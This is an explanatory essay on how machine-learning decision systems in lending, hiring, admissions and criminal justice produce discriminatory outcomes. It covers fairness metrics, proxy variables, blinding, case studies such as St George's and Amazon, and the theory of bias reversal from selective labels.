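# Sources of discriminatory outcomes in machine learning decision systems

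## What does it mean for a decision model to discriminate?

A decision model is a statistical rule that turns facts about a person into a prediction that an organisation acts on. Banks use such models to decide who can borrow, employers use them to filter job applications, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Much of their appeal is accuracy. In the introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note that data-driven decisions have outperformed expert judgement in many direct comparisons on fixed tasks. But a model can favour one group over another even when nobody intended it, and people disagree about when this counts as discrimination.

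### From records to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system from start to finish. The lender begins with records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, the facts the model may use, such as income, occupation and debt history. It also holds a label, the recorded answer the model should predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. With 1,000 records, the lender might fit the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions and keep 300 for a final test.

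The label can differ from the ground truth, which is the fact the lender cares about. Lenders want to know who is creditworthy, and they use repayment records as a stand-in. Barocas and colleagues point out that creditworthiness is a construct invented for the business of lending, rather than a property that people have or lack.

Fitting the model means searching for the function *f* that makes the total error on the training records as small as possible. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the most common way to add up the error:

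L(*f*) = Σ (*f*(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the list of features for borrower *i*, and yᵢ is 1 if that borrower repaid and 0 if not. A score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the borrower repaid and 0.81 if they defaulted. With enough data, the best possible score for a given set of features is the share of borrowers with those features who repaid. The sum does not refer to groups of people.

A score becomes a decision only when the lender picks a cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on costs. Suppose a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns. An applicant who will repay with probability *p* then brings an expected gain of *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. So the lender approves applicants who score above 0.8. Software may then send a refusal by itself, or a bank employee may look at the recommendation and decide. But *Discrimination, artificial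 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, warns that people tend to follow a computer's advice, sometimes to reduce their own responsibility.

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Leaving them out of a model's inputs does not remove the information they carry, because permitted inputs, such as a postcode, can carry some of it. These inputs are called proxy variables, and many weak ones can be strong in combination. *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, gives web browsing as an example. Visits to pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female in the United States, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together identify a person's sex much more accurately.

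### Learning with labels and without them

The loan model uses supervised learning, which needs a label for every training example. To train a spam filter, for example, people label messages as spam or not spam, and the software finds the phrases and sender addresses that go with each label.

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data. A bank might use k-means clustering to sort its customers by income and spending. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The data don't include a correct group for each customer, so there is no right answer against which to count mistakes.

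In self-supervised pretraining, a model learns to predict one part of a text from another part, so nobody has to label the data. Word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, are trained this way on large collections of text, and they still pick up social patterns. Hellström and colleagues recount that in embeddings trained on Google News articles, "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male". Suresh and Guttag describe later work, from 2018, that found that embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflected the stereotypes of that decade. Large language models also begin with this kind of training, usually by predicting the next word.

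### Bias and discrimination

"Bias" has several meanings in this field. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is off on average in one direction. Amazon's delivery estimates would be biased in this sense if they were always a few hours too early, even though this has nothing to do with social groups. Barocas and colleagues contrast this example with a 2016 investigation of where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the share of White residents whose homes qualified was over double the share of Black residents. Amazon defended the system on grounds of cost and efficiency, and race was not an explicit factor. The gap could have arisen even if every estimate was accurate. Whether such a gap is discrimination depends on whether it is justified and whether it does harm, and judging that requires some knowledge of history. A system that happened to favour ZIP codes ending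 in an odd digit, for example, would not have caused the same outcry.

Statistical bias and discrimination can occur separately. A model that overstates every applicant's risk by the same amount is statistically biased, but it need not disadvantage any group. A model that predicts repayment perfectly may still refuse more people from a group that past injustice has left poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses this problem under the heading of accurate data about an unjust world. Current usage often doesn't separate bias from discrimination. For example, Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, includes both inaccurate and discriminatory outcomes in a single definition. "Discrimination" also has a harmless sense, since a loan model is meant to tell good risks from bad. Zuiderveen Borgesius calls this "differentiation" and keeps "discrimination" for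 the objectionable or illegal kind.

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025) gives the example of an employer who announces a dislike of women in the workplace and hires a man. Disparate impact requires no such intent and arises when a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer may argue that workers have to reach the shelves, and the applicants may reply that a step stool would do. A statistical gap alone does not create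 liability. The scope of the doctrine is now in dispute, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) set out demanding conditions for plaintiffs.

A lender that rates women lower because they are women is practicing disparate treatment. Most of the debate about models concerns disparate impact, in which a score does not use sex or race as an input but outcomes still differ along those lines.

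### Four ways to measure a gap

Researchers have proposed dozens of numerical criteria for fairness, but four are enough to follow most of the debate. An imaginary lender can illustrate all four. It has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. The lender's model approves 60 people in group A, of whom 50 repay, and 36 in group B, of whom 30 repay.

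| | Group A | Group B | Measure that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 50 | 30 | |
| Approved, defaults | 10 | 6 | |
| Refused, would have repaid | 10 | 10 | |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 30 | 54 | |
| Approval rate | 60/100 = 60% | 36/100 = 36% | Demographic parity |
| True positive rate | 50/60 = 83% | 30/40 = 75% | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 6/60 = 10% | Equalized odds |
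| Precision | 50/60 = 83% | 30/36 = 83% | Equal precision |

Write D = 1 for a person whom the model approves, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and G for the person's group. The definitions are then:

- Demographic parity: equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, so that P(D = 1 | G) is the same for A and B.
- Equal opportunity: equal rates of favourable decisions among the people in each group who qualify, so that P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) is the same.
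- Equalized odds: equal opportunity, plus equal false positive rates, so that P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) is the same as well.
- Equal precision: the same share of favourable decisions proving correct in each group, so that P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G) is the same.

The lender satisfies only equal precision. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equal precision "predictive parity".

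The lender can reasonably defend the model on the grounds that approved loans are equally safe in both groups, with five in six repaid. But a creditworthy applicant from group B can reasonably object to the refusals. The model wrongly refuses ten people in each group, which is one in six of the good payers in A and one in four in B. People who will default are also more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A.

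Demographic parity shows the widest gap, and it is the measure Hardt and colleagues criticize. A perfect model would approve the 60 people in group A and the 40 in group B who would repay, which would satisfy the other three measures but fail this one. A lender could also meet demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Parity can be expensive, too. To approve 60 people in group B, the lender would have to accept at least 20 defaults. If each default costs four times what a good loan earns, the lender loses money on the group even if it finds all 40 people who would repay. It could instead approve fewer people in group A, but then it would turn away business it wants.

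These objections depend heavily on the label. If unequal treatment caused group B's lower repayment rate, or if the records misstate it, measures that take repayment as given reproduce that inequality or error. Some people also hold that all groups have an equal claim to certain goods, whatever the predictions. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment or admissions and hard to justify for predicting crime.

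In 2016, a dispute arose over whether COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, discriminated against Black defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. These ratings were false positives, which harm the person here, whereas a false positive in lending gets someone a loan. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups, meaning they had equal precision. Both findings were accurate, and Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool cannot equalise precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate across groups that reoffend at different rates.

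Which gap matters is still an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions on it. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that only one of the statistical criteria is necessary for fairness: a given score should correspond to the same real frequency in every group. Lily Hu objected in 2025 that no imperfect model can achieve this for every group a person belongs to. Also in 2025, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King looked at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is 1 for group A and 0.6 for group B in the loan table. They treat such a difference as initial evidence of unfairness. Deborah Hellman had already cautioned that the ratio changes with the base rate, so a difference can only suggest that something is wrong.

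### Where discrimination can enter

None of the four measures identifies a cause. As Barocas and colleagues observe, a spiteful loan officer and an unequal society can produce the same table, but the remedies would differ. The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never sees.

Suresh and Guttag divide the possible causes into seven, in rough order from data collection to use. Historical bias exists in the world even when the data describe it perfectly, as with the word embeddings. Representation bias comes from a sample with too few people from some group. Measurement bias comes from a feature or label that is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure, such as arrests used to measure crime. Aggregation bias arises when one model covers groups for whom the same input means different things. For example, a general language tool may classify a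 local rapper's lyrics as a threat. Learning bias comes from modelling choices, such as shrinking a model in a way that reduces its accuracy on rare cases. Evaluation bias occurs when a failure goes undetected because the test data leave out the people it affects. Deployment bias occurs when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose, such as using a tool for predicting reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

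The source of discrimination affects whether more data will help. In one example, a researcher's model misses heart attacks in women because its training data contains too few such cases, and adding records from women improves it. A colleague's hiring model marks women down, and adding records from women doesn't help because the labels are ratings by people who had already marked women down.

The hiring case illustrates the most familiar claim about why models discriminate, that a model trained on past decisions reproduces the bias in them. A second claim is that methods which learn without labels make discrimination hard to detect. The loan table gives some support to this, because without a record of who repaid, an auditor could compute the approval rates but not the other three rows of percentages. A third claim is that a model will not satisfy an ethical constraint unless someone writes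 it in. The error sum that the lender minimises has no term for fairness, so on this view any fairness in the result is a by-product of accuracy.

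## How does a model learn discrimination from past decisions?

In the 1970s St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of its applicants based on a written form. Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, thought a computer could do this initial screening. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and then wrote a program to imitate them. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped a program would be more consistent than a panel. In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants, and their grades agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was screening every applicant.

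The form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, and women lost three points on average. When staff reviewed the program and questioned such rules, Franglen told them the rules came from data on earlier admissions and made little difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, reported that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. A minister confirmed in Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, *St George's Medical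 School*, 1988).

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had added no prejudice of its own and had only copied what the panel was already doing. The 1979 trial could not have exposed the prejudice because it scored the program on agreement with the panel. A program that departed from the panel only to interview the 60 applicants in 2,000 excluded by prejudice would have scored 97%, lower than the 100% for a program that copied every decision.

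Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the old admission files as the program's training data. Franglen seems to have adjusted the rules himself until they matched the panel's decisions, whereas machine learning makes such adjustments automatically to match past decisions. The school was probably no worse than its rivals. Lowry and Macpherson noted that 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. According to IEEE Spectrum, St George's differed from other schools because its prejudice existed as written rules, which gave the Commission concrete evidence.

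### Amazon and Earnest

Amazon's recruiting tool is a better-known example, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people who knew the project. They told Reuters that from 2014 a team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using some 50,000 terms from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

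Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but other terms could still have the same effect. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Dastin's report describes models that picked up patterns in past résumés, but it doesn't specify which label they predicted, so it doesn't quite establish the usual reading that the tool copied sexist hiring decisions. According to the report, besides being sexist, the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced results that were close to random.

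In the third case, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Attorney General's press release, lists among the allegations "training its models based on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". According to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's model for refinancing loans began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they expected them to predict default. Until 2018 underwriters could also overrule the model on approval and price, for example by giving better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no written policy for such exceptions and did not routinely record them. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest then designed a second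 model, for new student loans, wholly or partly to replicate the earlier decisions, which is the part of the case that most resembles St George's.

Until September 2017 the refinancing model also used the average default rate at the applicant's college, and the Attorney General alleges that this proxy penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denies all the allegations and admitted none of them when it settled. The settlement took the place of litigation, so no court has tested them. Earnest agreed to test its models every year for unfair lending and to keep an inventory of the data used to train each one. Mobley v. Workday, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, raises related legal questions.

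### What the model is fitted to

The loan model's score was the share of similar past borrowers who had repaid. When the label is a past decision instead, the score is a forecast of what the old selectors would have done. Let H = 1 if a past selector accepted the applicant and Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact do well. The fitted score for someone with features x is

s(x) = P(H = 1 | x)

while the organisation would like to know

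q(x) = P(Y = 1 | x).

The two differ wherever selectors were too harsh or too lenient towards people with features x. Fitting can't correct the difference because the records contain H but not Y. It counts any departure from the selectors' habits as an error, even a fairer one. Training on outcomes such as repayment instead of decisions changes the target but has its own problems.

A model can learn discrimination from past decisions even if the selectors followed no rule. If a panel marks down foreign names on some days and not on others, those names still have a lower acceptance rate, and that difference is enough for the model to learn from.

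### Hiding the attribute

One remedy is to withhold the protected attribute from the model, which researchers call blinding or "fairness through unawareness". This is normal practice in lending, and Sharma (2026), of the lender Upstart, describes it in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* as the typical way to minimise disparate treatment. However, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls unawareness ineffective because of proxy variables.

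Suppose that past selectors accepted 70% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally qualified applicants from group B. The groups are the same size, and 90% of A live in one set of postcodes while 90% of B live in another. A new model takes postcode as an input, but not group.

In the mostly-A postcodes, nine applicants in ten belong to A, so the past acceptance rate there was 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. In the mostly-B postcodes it was 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%. The model predicts these same rates, so if the organisation accepts everyone with a score above 50%, it accepts all the applicants from the mostly-A postcodes and none from the mostly-B postcodes. It therefore accepts 90% of A and 10% of B. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates grows from 30 percentage points under the selectors to 80 under the blind model.

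The result depends on how closely postcode follows group, as the table shows for the same cut-off.

| What the model can use | Score, A or mostly-A postcode | Score, B or mostly-B postcode | A accepted | B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group itself | 70% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Postcode that matches group for 90% | 67% | 43% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Postcode that matches group for 70% | 61% | 49% | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
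| Postcode that matches group for 60% | 58% | 52% | 100% | 100% | None |

The cut-off widens the gap between A and B. The blind scores favour A less than the selectors did. If the organisation used each score as an applicant's chance of acceptance in a lottery, it would accept 67% of applicants from one set of postcodes and 43% from the other, or about 65% of A and 45% of B. That gap is about 19 points, down from the original 30. The old selectors were inconsistent, and so accepted four in ten of B. A fixed cut-off removes that inconsistency by accepting everyone who scores above it and rejecting everyone who scores below it.

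The example is harsher than most real cases because the applicants are equally qualified and only their postcodes vary. In a real case, a strong applicant from a mostly-B postcode could still be accepted. Blinding works completely in the last row, but only because the organisation has room for everyone. If it had places for only half the applicants and took them in order of score, it would accept 60% of A and 40% of B.

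In *Study of the influence of a biased database*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring and found the same dependence on the strength of the proxy. They generated 5,000 recruitment rounds at a time, each with five candidates and one job. Every candidate had job-related measures, attributes on which a recruiter might discriminate, and permitted variables correlated with those attributes. The researchers trained five standard kinds of model on the results and counted how often each picked the candidate an unbiased recruiter would have chosen. Models trained on unbiased records did so about 97% of the time, but training on biased records reduced this to about 55% in the worst cases.

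Wang and colleagues then removed the discriminatory attributes from the training data. When the remaining variables were only weakly correlated with those attributes (0.2) and the bias was strongest, predictions improved by around 25% on average. At a correlation of 0.8, removing the attributes made almost no difference. To find out why, the researchers examined the fitted models in one scenario. Logistic regression put no significant weight on the correlated variables when the attributes were available, but it generally did once they were removed, and more reliably so when the correlation or the bias was stronger.

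A common test of bias is to change only a person's protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. A blind model always passes because the attribute is not one of its inputs. But in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove that wherever a proxy exists, it is possible to construct two decision rules that give the same answer for every real person, even though only one uses the attribute. Their example uses a well-known set of German credit records in which no single woman had borrowed to buy a car. Within those records, a rule that approves certain single applicants who want a car loan approves only men, although it does not use sex.

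### Finding proxies one at a time

A lender might try to find and remove proxies for group membership. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables" without clear guidance from regulators on where to draw the lines. Correlation is a poor guide because a feature that reveals little on average can still reveal some people's group membership. For instance, few members of an ethnic group might join a small ethnic association, but nearly everyone in the association would be a member of that group.

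Sharma therefore proposes to test each feature by its most revealing value. The test flags a feature if, for some value or range of values, the share of people with that value who belong to the group reaches a threshold. The threshold has to vary with the size of the group. In the postcode example, living in a mostly-B postcode is nine times as common among B as among A. If the groups are equal in size, 90% of the people there belong to B. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the same ratio would give a share of only 22%, so a fixed threshold of, say, 95% would almost never catch a proxy for it. Sharma instead fixes the strength of the evidence and calculates a separate threshold for each group.

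Removing a flagged feature reduces accuracy, since many proxies are also useful predictors. The length of a person's credit history, for example, helps to predict repayment but also indicates age. One solution is to trim the longest histories so that they no longer single out older people, while shorter ones still count. Sharma's method generalises this by computing a correction for each record from the other features. In tests on synthetic and public data, it kept more predictive value than removal did. But it handles features one at a time, so it could miss many weak clues that together act as a proxy, as in a browsing history.

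This limitation matters most for images and free text, where there is no list of variables to inspect. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists had generally assumed was almost impossible. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. The models reached 91 to 99% on X-rays, 87 to 96% on chest CT scans and 81% on mammograms.

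The researchers could not find where the information was. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 55%, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave no more than 65%. In most cases, the models did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable.

Results vary by type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. This makes little difference for blinding a model to race, because those characteristics still act as a proxy, though perhaps one that works only in some hospitals.

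A diagnostic model that can recover race could still give it no weight. Gichoya and colleagues themselves say that this ability is not the important issue.

### An experiment with admissions files

Whether a model uses such information depends on the labels, and a study of graduate admissions has measured how much. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy from the 2025–2026 cycle. Admissions officers had given each application a score between 4 and 20, with most between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then added a known bias by raising each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowering each woman's by a random amount with the same average, for values of b from 0 to 2.5. When b was 2.5, men gained five points on average relative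 to women. This is a very large bias, but because the researchers knew its exact size, they could trace its effect through the model.

The models' inputs were embeddings of résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model, in this case one from OpenAI, produces from a text. The researchers left out gender and other explicit demographic fields, then fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to the biased scores.

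To measure bias they borrowed from audit studies, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. They made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles and references to things like fraternities. The bias of a model is the average difference between the scores it gives to the two versions. Isley and colleagues proved that, when the added bias depends only on gender,

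bias of the model = bias with true labels + 2b × e

where e is the average rise in the estimated probability that an applicant is male when the female version replaces the male one in reverse, that is, when "she" becomes "he". If the text held no trace of gender, e would be zero and the model could not inherit the bias at all. If it gave gender away completely, e could be as high as 1 and the model would inherit everything.

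The measured value of e was 0.91. A model trained to guess gender from the embeddings had an AUC of 99.6%, even though no gender field was present. As b grew, the bias of the admissions model grew almost exactly as the formula predicted. At b = 2.5, the formula predicts that the male version of an application scores about 3.9 points higher than the female version. The programme in the experiment admits the top 20% by score, and at that level of bias the share of women among those admitted fell to practically zero. The true quality of the class also fell, because less qualified men displaced more qualified women.

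Isley and colleagues write that models can "inherit and amplify" bias. These figures clearly show the inheritance. The amplification resembles that in the postcode example. Each point of bias in the labels became only about 0.9 of a point in the scores, but ranking then turned a difference in scores into a class without women. Fitted scores also tend to vary less than the labels they come from, because random noise averages out, so a gap of a given size pushes more people across a cut-off.

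Unexpectedly, the model trained on the true scores, with no added bias, scored the male version of an application 0.64 points (±0.56) lower than the female version. The officers themselves did not seem to be biased, since men's and women's scores did not differ significantly among applicants with similar qualifications. The researchers think the embeddings missed some real strengths that were more common among the women, so the model used signs of being female as a stand-in for them. They suggest that something similar could have happened at Amazon. If its models lacked some job-related facts that were correlated with gender, they could have learned to penalize the word "women's" even from fair hiring records. The researchers have no evidence about Amazon's models, but their suggestion weakens the Amazon case as proof that a model copied prejudice.

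### Three repairs that fell short

The researchers tried three established ways of removing gender from the model.

Redaction removes the signals before the model reads the text, for example by changing "he" and "she" to "they" and replacing names with a placeholder. This makes the two versions of an application identical, so a model that reads redacted text passes the audit automatically. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.3%, using subtle patterns in what people had written and done. The admissions model could use the same patterns to reproduce the bias, so a perfect audit result was no evidence that the bias had gone away.

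Orthogonalization adjusts the embeddings until they no longer correlate with gender. If it fully succeeded, each gender's share of the admitted class would equal its share of the applicants. This outcome, called demographic parity, penalises whichever group is better qualified. In the experiment, orthogonalization left moderate bias and produced a weaker admitted class than the best alternative did. Isley and colleagues add that the method might itself count as illegal gender balancing.

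Marginalization has the model score both the male and the female version of each application, then takes a weighted average of the two scores. This also guarantees a perfect audit result. But it penalized qualified women by removing the small advantage the model had given them, which had been making up for strengths missing from the embeddings. Marginalization did better overall than the other two repairs, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the researchers' own method, and the class it admitted was less well prepared.

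Their method uses only information that someone has judged relevant, rather than deleting suspect information from a rich text. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of a recommendation. A language model then filled in the measures from each file, and they call the result a rubric embedding. Gender was hard to predict from it, with an AUC of 61.7%, and models that used it showed almost no audit bias at any value of b. These models also selected the most balanced and highest-scoring classes of all the methods.

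Models with access to the full text predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric models did, but the true scores less accurately. Part of their apparent skill came from reproducing the bias. An organisation with only the biased scores to test against, as St George's had in 1979, would have wrongly chosen a full-text model.

These results call for caution, partly because the researchers drew on the officers' own scoring guide to build the rubric and then used the same officers' scores as the truth, which gives the rubric an advantage. They therefore repeated the test with the first-year grades of students who had enrolled in 2024. The rubric again selected stronger students, and the gender balance changed much less as the bias grew. The bias was also artificial and conveniently simple, since it depended only on gender. When the researchers instead made the bias favor majors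 in economics, business and engineering, which more men had taken, the rubric models still passed the audit and chose more women than the full-text models. But the quality of the classes they selected declined and eventually fell below that of the full-text models, because the rubric listed those majors as legitimate considerations and so could not keep the bias out.

### Is blinding worth defending?

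The case for blinding is stronger than its reputation suggests. St George's is not an example of blinding failing, because the program deliberately derived race from surname and birthplace and deducted points for it. Without those inputs, the 15-point penalty for a foreign name could not have worked as it did. The postcode table also shows a benefit from blinding when the labels are biased. A model that knew the group would have accepted all of A and none of B, while hiding the group reduced the gap from 100 points to 80, or to much less with a weaker proxy. Wang and colleagues found large benefits at a correlation of 0.2 and note that a correlation of 0.8 is almost never found in management research. This is more reassuring for a short form with a few fields than for a file of essays and letters, where many weak signals add up.

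The rubric study can even count as a defence of blinding, since a rubric is a strict form of it. The models that did best had the least information about gender. The attempt to subtract gender from a text that contained a lot of information about it failed.

The law also supports blinding, at least as a safeguard against disparate treatment, and blinding is simple to explain. Isley and colleagues left out gender because a deployed admissions model probably could not legally include it. An applicant has an understandable grievance against a school that takes off points because she is a woman, even if the statistics support doing so, and a rule against using the attribute directly addresses that grievance. The rule does much less to prevent disparate impact.

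An organisation that discards the attribute may lose the means to check its own results. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, describes a consensus that blinding alone will not prevent discriminatory effects, and adds that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. St George's had this problem because its paper forms contained enough to work out an applicant's probable race but no reliable record of it, so nobody could compare the racial mix of students admitted with that of applicants. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. Keeping such data for checks while withholding them from the model would avoid this problem.

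Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, make the more radical objection that the model should use race as an input. They argue that a concern for fairness may change how a college uses its predictions, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but should not change how it makes them. In their college admissions example, including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

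Suppose that group A can afford coaching for an entrance test and most of group B can't. Among applicants with a certain middling score, 55% of those from A and 75% of those from B would graduate, because the same score is a greater achievement without coaching. If there are equal numbers of each, a model without data on group membership predicts 65% for all of them, and a college that requires 70% rejects them all. A model that includes group membership predicts 75% for the B applicants, so the college admits them and gets more students from B and more graduates.

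The argument holds only if the label is worth predicting. In the coaching example, the label is graduation, and including the group in the model corrects a mistake about B. In the postcode example, the label is the selectors' decision, so the same information makes the model reproduce their prejudice more accurately. A college could still repair the damage with separate cut-offs, but only if it already knew that A and B were equally qualified. It could not learn this from the records, where a prejudice of 30 points looks the same as a real difference in ability.

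## Does biased data always produce a biased model?

Unlike the St George's program, a model trained on outcomes, such as which borrowers repaid, does not copy past decisions directly. But the records cover only people who were selected, so a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes recorded this way selective labels.

Biased data does not always produce a model biased in the same direction, despite the slogan "bias in, bias out". In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) showed mathematically that, in one common way of training a model, more prejudice in past selection decisions makes the model more favourable to the disfavoured group. They call this bias reversal.

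### A prejudiced interviewer

The result depends on three assumptions: the data include outcomes only for people the selector chose, the selector holds one group to a higher standard than the other, and the selector sees relevant information that isn't in the data, such as how an applicant came across in an interview.

The prejudice takes a form that economists call taste-based discrimination. The selector acts as if choosing someone from the disfavoured group carried an extra cost, whether out of dislike or because of a mistaken belief. For hiring, this gives a simple threshold rule. The interviewer hires an applicant from group A if

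P(Y = 1 | x, u) ≥ c

and an applicant from group B only if

P(Y = 1 | x, u) ≥ c + τ.

Here Y = 1 means that the applicant would do well in the job, x is the information in the applicant's file, and u is what only the interviewer sees. The symbol c is the ordinary threshold, and τ measures the prejudice.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, all with identical files. Half of each group are strong applicants with an 80% chance of doing well, and half are weak applicants with a 40% chance. Only the interviewer can tell them apart. The interviewer requires at least a 35% chance of doing well to hire someone from A but, because of prejudice, at least 55% to hire someone from B. The interviewer therefore hires everyone from A but only the 50 strong applicants from B.

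An engineer could train a model on these records in three ways:

| What the model predicts | Whose records it uses | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Hired applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 100/100 = 100% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Success, counting the unhired as failures | All applicants | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |

The true chance of success is 60% in both groups. The model of success among hires favours B because the prejudiced interviewer hired only B's best applicants, and the file doesn't show that they were the best. The other two models favour A.

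Rambachan and Roth prove a theorem for each row. For success among hires, they split the prediction into two parts:

prediction for B = average for everyone in B with that file + average hidden advantage of those hired

More prejudice raises the hiring bar for B, which leaves the first part unchanged and never lowers the second. The prediction for B therefore never falls as prejudice grows, while the prediction for A stays the same. The theorems for the other two rows follow because a higher bar can only reduce the share of B who get hired and the share who get hired and then succeed, so both of those models inherit the bias.

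Biased data may or may not produce a biased model, depending on whether prejudice changes who is in the records or what is recorded about them. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, every application had a score and the researchers altered those scores, so the models inherited the bias.

The original version of the argument concerns police searches, where prejudice produces more records about the disfavoured group. Officers search a pedestrian if they think the chance of finding contraband is high enough, and prejudiced officers set a lower bar for Black pedestrians. They search only the most suspicious-looking white people but many unsuspicious Black people, so their searches of Black people find contraband less often than fair officers' searches would. A model trained on the results therefore gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores than one trained on fair officers' searches.

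### What the theorem leaves open

Bias reversal compares more prejudiced selectors with less prejudiced ones. It doesn't imply that the model is fair, or that group B will do better than group A. If B's files are weaker because of unequal schooling, for example, a model that predicts success could still reject most of B. The theorem implies only that the model would have rejected at least as many if the interviewer had been fair.

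A forecast is still inaccurate when its bias is reversed. In the example, an organisation that hired everyone with a predicted success rate above 70% would take all of B and none of A, although the groups are equally good. B's recruits would do worse than predicted. Rambachan and Roth distinguish between the statistical error in a forecast, which grows with the prejudice, and the direction in which that error pushes decisions. By the same logic, helping a group can later harm it. If a college lowers its bar to admit more members of a group, those students will on average do less well than others with the same files, and a model trained on their grades may mark down future applicants from that group.

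Extreme prejudice removes the evidence. With a bar of 85%, the interviewer would hire nobody from B, and the records would contain no outcomes for B. The theorem does not cover that case, and a model would have to guess outcomes for B from data on people in A.

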